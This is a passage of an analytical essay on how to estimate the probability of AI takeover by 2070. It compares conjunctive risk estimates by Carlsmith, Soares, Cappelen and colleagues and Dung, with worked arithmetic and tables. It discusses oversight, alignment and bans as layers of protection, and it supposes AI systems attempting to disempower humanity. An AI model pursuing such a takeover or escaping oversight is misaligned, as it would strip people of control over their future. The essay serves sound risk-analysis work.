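A third commenter doubted that the critical moment has to come. If people keep improving their means of controlling AI, a system they couldn't control today may be controllable by the time someone builds it. An estimator who counts only the problems of alignment will miss this route to survival. But the commenter thought that, at the present pace of development, control of superintelligent systems was no more certain to work than alignment.

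### Reaching a safe state

Lifland wanted Carlsmith to ask how humanity reaches a safe state. He compares reaching one to playing a strategy board game, in which players look for positions from which they are confident of winning. For AI, such a position might combine an agreement among the main developers to slow down, weaker aligned systems that police the others, and a lot of alignment research.

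He gives two reasons why estimates are low when readers are asked about catastrophe instead. First, they tend to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. They find it hard to allow for all the other developers who might deploy one later. Second, people tend to avoid very high probabilities, even though the number of developers may justify them.

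Suppose each year brings a 2% chance of takeover and a 5% chance of reaching a permanently safe state, and these chances stay the same until one of the two happens. The chance that takeover comes first is 2/(2 + 5), or about 29%. If the chance of reaching safety is only 1% a year, the chance that takeover comes first rises to about 67%, even though the annual chance of takeover is still 2%. A forecaster who estimated only the annual chance of takeover would miss this difference.

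Carlsmith objected that a forecast of reaching a really good future would have to cover misuse, disappointing outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. But he accepted that a state in which nobody deploys disempowering systems is important, and that his report could have made this clearer. Lifland's requirement can be limited to reaching that state. The requirement still depends on the deadline, because humanity could reach 2070 without a takeover and still not be safe.

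### Four layers of protection

Cappelen and colleagues multiplied the chances that each of four ways of surviving would fail: scientific barriers, a ban, alignment and oversight. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and each of the four is harder to sustain for that long. A ban has to last even though each country would gain by breaking it. Oversight depends on fallible people and shutdown switches. Even a 0.1% risk of destruction each year adds up to 63% over a thousand years.

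Cappelen and colleagues show how the total varies with the chance that each way works, given that the ones before it have failed.

| View | Barriers | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopes mainly for alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopes mainly for a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
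| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, even though their estimates of each layer's chance of failing differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues also describe someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of holding, and they put that person's risk estimate at 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴).

They conclude that the risk is at least 5% or so and that optimists need strong assumptions to get a lower figure. If scientific barriers and a ban together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, then alignment and oversight together need at least a 75% chance to keep the risk from exceeding 5%. That isn't a very strong assumption, since giving alignment a 50% chance, and oversight 50% if alignment fails, already yields 75%. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is also just the result of four 50% answers, so it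 only weakly supports the conclusion.

The layers can also affect one another. Better oversight could make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system destroys humanity. Layers can also fail for the same reason, since AI systems in conflict with humans would be both hard to align and hard to oversee. If the moderate optimist therefore lowers the chance that oversight works to 25%, the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%.

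Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the four layers may leave out some of the ways humanity could survive. For example, many superhuman AI systems might restrain one another, even if none was aligned and no human could control them. Adding a fifth category for "everything else" wouldn't solve this, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung therefore treats the estimate from the four layers as an upper bound on the risk. An estimate built from the steps to a catastrophe is a lower bound, since it may leave out some of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

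In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the point in principle and are willing to add a balance among AI systems as a fifth way to survive. If this had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from 66% to 52%. But they doubt that their method overestimates the risk by much. They compare it to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better party, and they expect such a list to be nearly complete. However, people can list those reasons because they have seen others miss parties, and nobody has yet seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI.

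The result isn't an upper bound on the risk of takeover, because Cappelen and colleagues count a world under lenient AI rule as survival. A balance among misaligned AI systems could also leave people alive with no say in their future. If AI systems controlled a tenth of the futures where humanity survives, the moderate optimist's 6.25% chance of destruction would correspond to a takeover risk of about 16%.

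Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can be read as claiming that three of these layers are missing, so humanity survives only if nobody builds superhuman AI. Bentham's Bulldog gives that a 10% chance, so someone who accepted the book's claim and kept the blogger's figure would put the risk at 90%. The blogger's own total is far lower because the later layers leave a risk of only 2.9% even if somebody builds such systems, whereas the book puts that risk near certainty. Harms attacks the blogger's multiplication but says the review gets the most important part right, since both sides consider the situation dire enough for drastic action.

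### When a requirement fails

To show what he wanted from Carlsmith, Soares gave a short example of survival as a conjunction. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, it needs

- at least 20 years to prepare (50%);
- a technical alignment problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%);
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%).

The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares presents the figures as what someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might say, not as his own estimates. That person would end up close to Soares's conclusion instead of Carlsmith's.

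Carlsmith found the example helpful but answered that the result depends mostly on whether humanity really needs all three. It surely has some chance if AGI arrives within 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If r is the chance of survival when at least one requirement fails, and survival is certain when none does, then

P(survival) = 22.5% + 77.5% × r.

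With r at 10%, survival is about 30%, and with r at 40% it is about 54%.

A single value for r is crude, because failing one requirement is less serious than failing all three. Suppose the requirements are independent. All three then hold 22.5% of the time, exactly one fails 45% of the time, and two or three fail 32.5% of the time. Meeting all three might not guarantee survival either, so suppose the chances of survival in these cases are 90%, 40% and 5%:

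0.225 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.325 × 0.05 ≈ 40%.

Nearly half of that comes from futures in which one requirement failed, so Carlsmith's objection matters a lot. But a 60% risk is still far above his own figure. He said he would like to work out a version of the argument that he could endorse, using his own probabilities.

### Comparing the two estimates

Soares did publish figures from both directions. His three premises for catastrophe by 2070 multiply to 77%, while his list of requirements goes with a risk of over 90%. Part of the gap may come from the dates, since the second figure covers "our lifetimes". He also says that the 77% is too low, because some catastrophes don't fit the premises and because he probably didn't raise the later probabilities enough. Anyone can make the same comparison:

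1. Choose one definition of takeover and one deadline, and use them for both estimates.
2. Estimate takeover from its steps, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
3. Separately, estimate the chance of avoiding takeover from its requirements, and include the chance of avoiding it when some of them fail.
4. Compare the first figure with 100% minus the second.

The list of requirements for survival has to cover different questions from the list of steps to takeover. If each requirement is just a takeover step with "not" in front of it, the two estimates will agree, but their agreement won't be evidence that either is right.

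Missing routes, unnecessary conditions and overlooked links between successes all make a product too low, whether it measures takeover or survival. The two figures will therefore often add up to less than 100%. If they add up to more, the estimator has overestimated at least one of them. Dung similarly points out that if the lower bound on the risk comes out above the upper bound, at least one of the bounds is wrong.

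Suppose an estimator assigns probabilities to the five general steps of a takeover by 2070: 80% that an AI is capable, 40% that one attempts it, 70% that it has the means, 50% that humans fail to stop it, and 80% that the result lasts. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of takeover. The same person then uses Soares's three requirements, with the allowances above, and gets a 40% chance of avoiding takeover. The two figures should add up to 100% but add up to only 49%, so the estimator looks for the missing 51 percentage points.

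| Change | Takeover from its steps | 100% minus survival |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 9% | 60% |
| Add a 10% chance of slow loss of control where no sudden takeover occurs | 18% | 60% |
| Drop the 20 years of preparation as unnecessary | 18% | 41% |
| Raise "one attempts it" to 60% and "humans fail to stop it" to 75% | 28% | 41% |

The first change adds a missing route. The second removes a requirement, on the grounds that an easy alignment problem and competent researchers would be enough even at short notice. The third corrects for dependence, since if one AI is capable of a takeover, many probably are, and one that has already acquired the means is likely to be hard to stop.

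That leaves a gap of 13 percentage points. The estimator could close it by adjusting a few more figures, but then the comparison would no longer test the estimates. Each change needs a reason that would have been just as good if the two numbers had agreed from the start. Without such a reason, it is better to report the risk as between 28% and 41% and say which probabilities the difference depends on.
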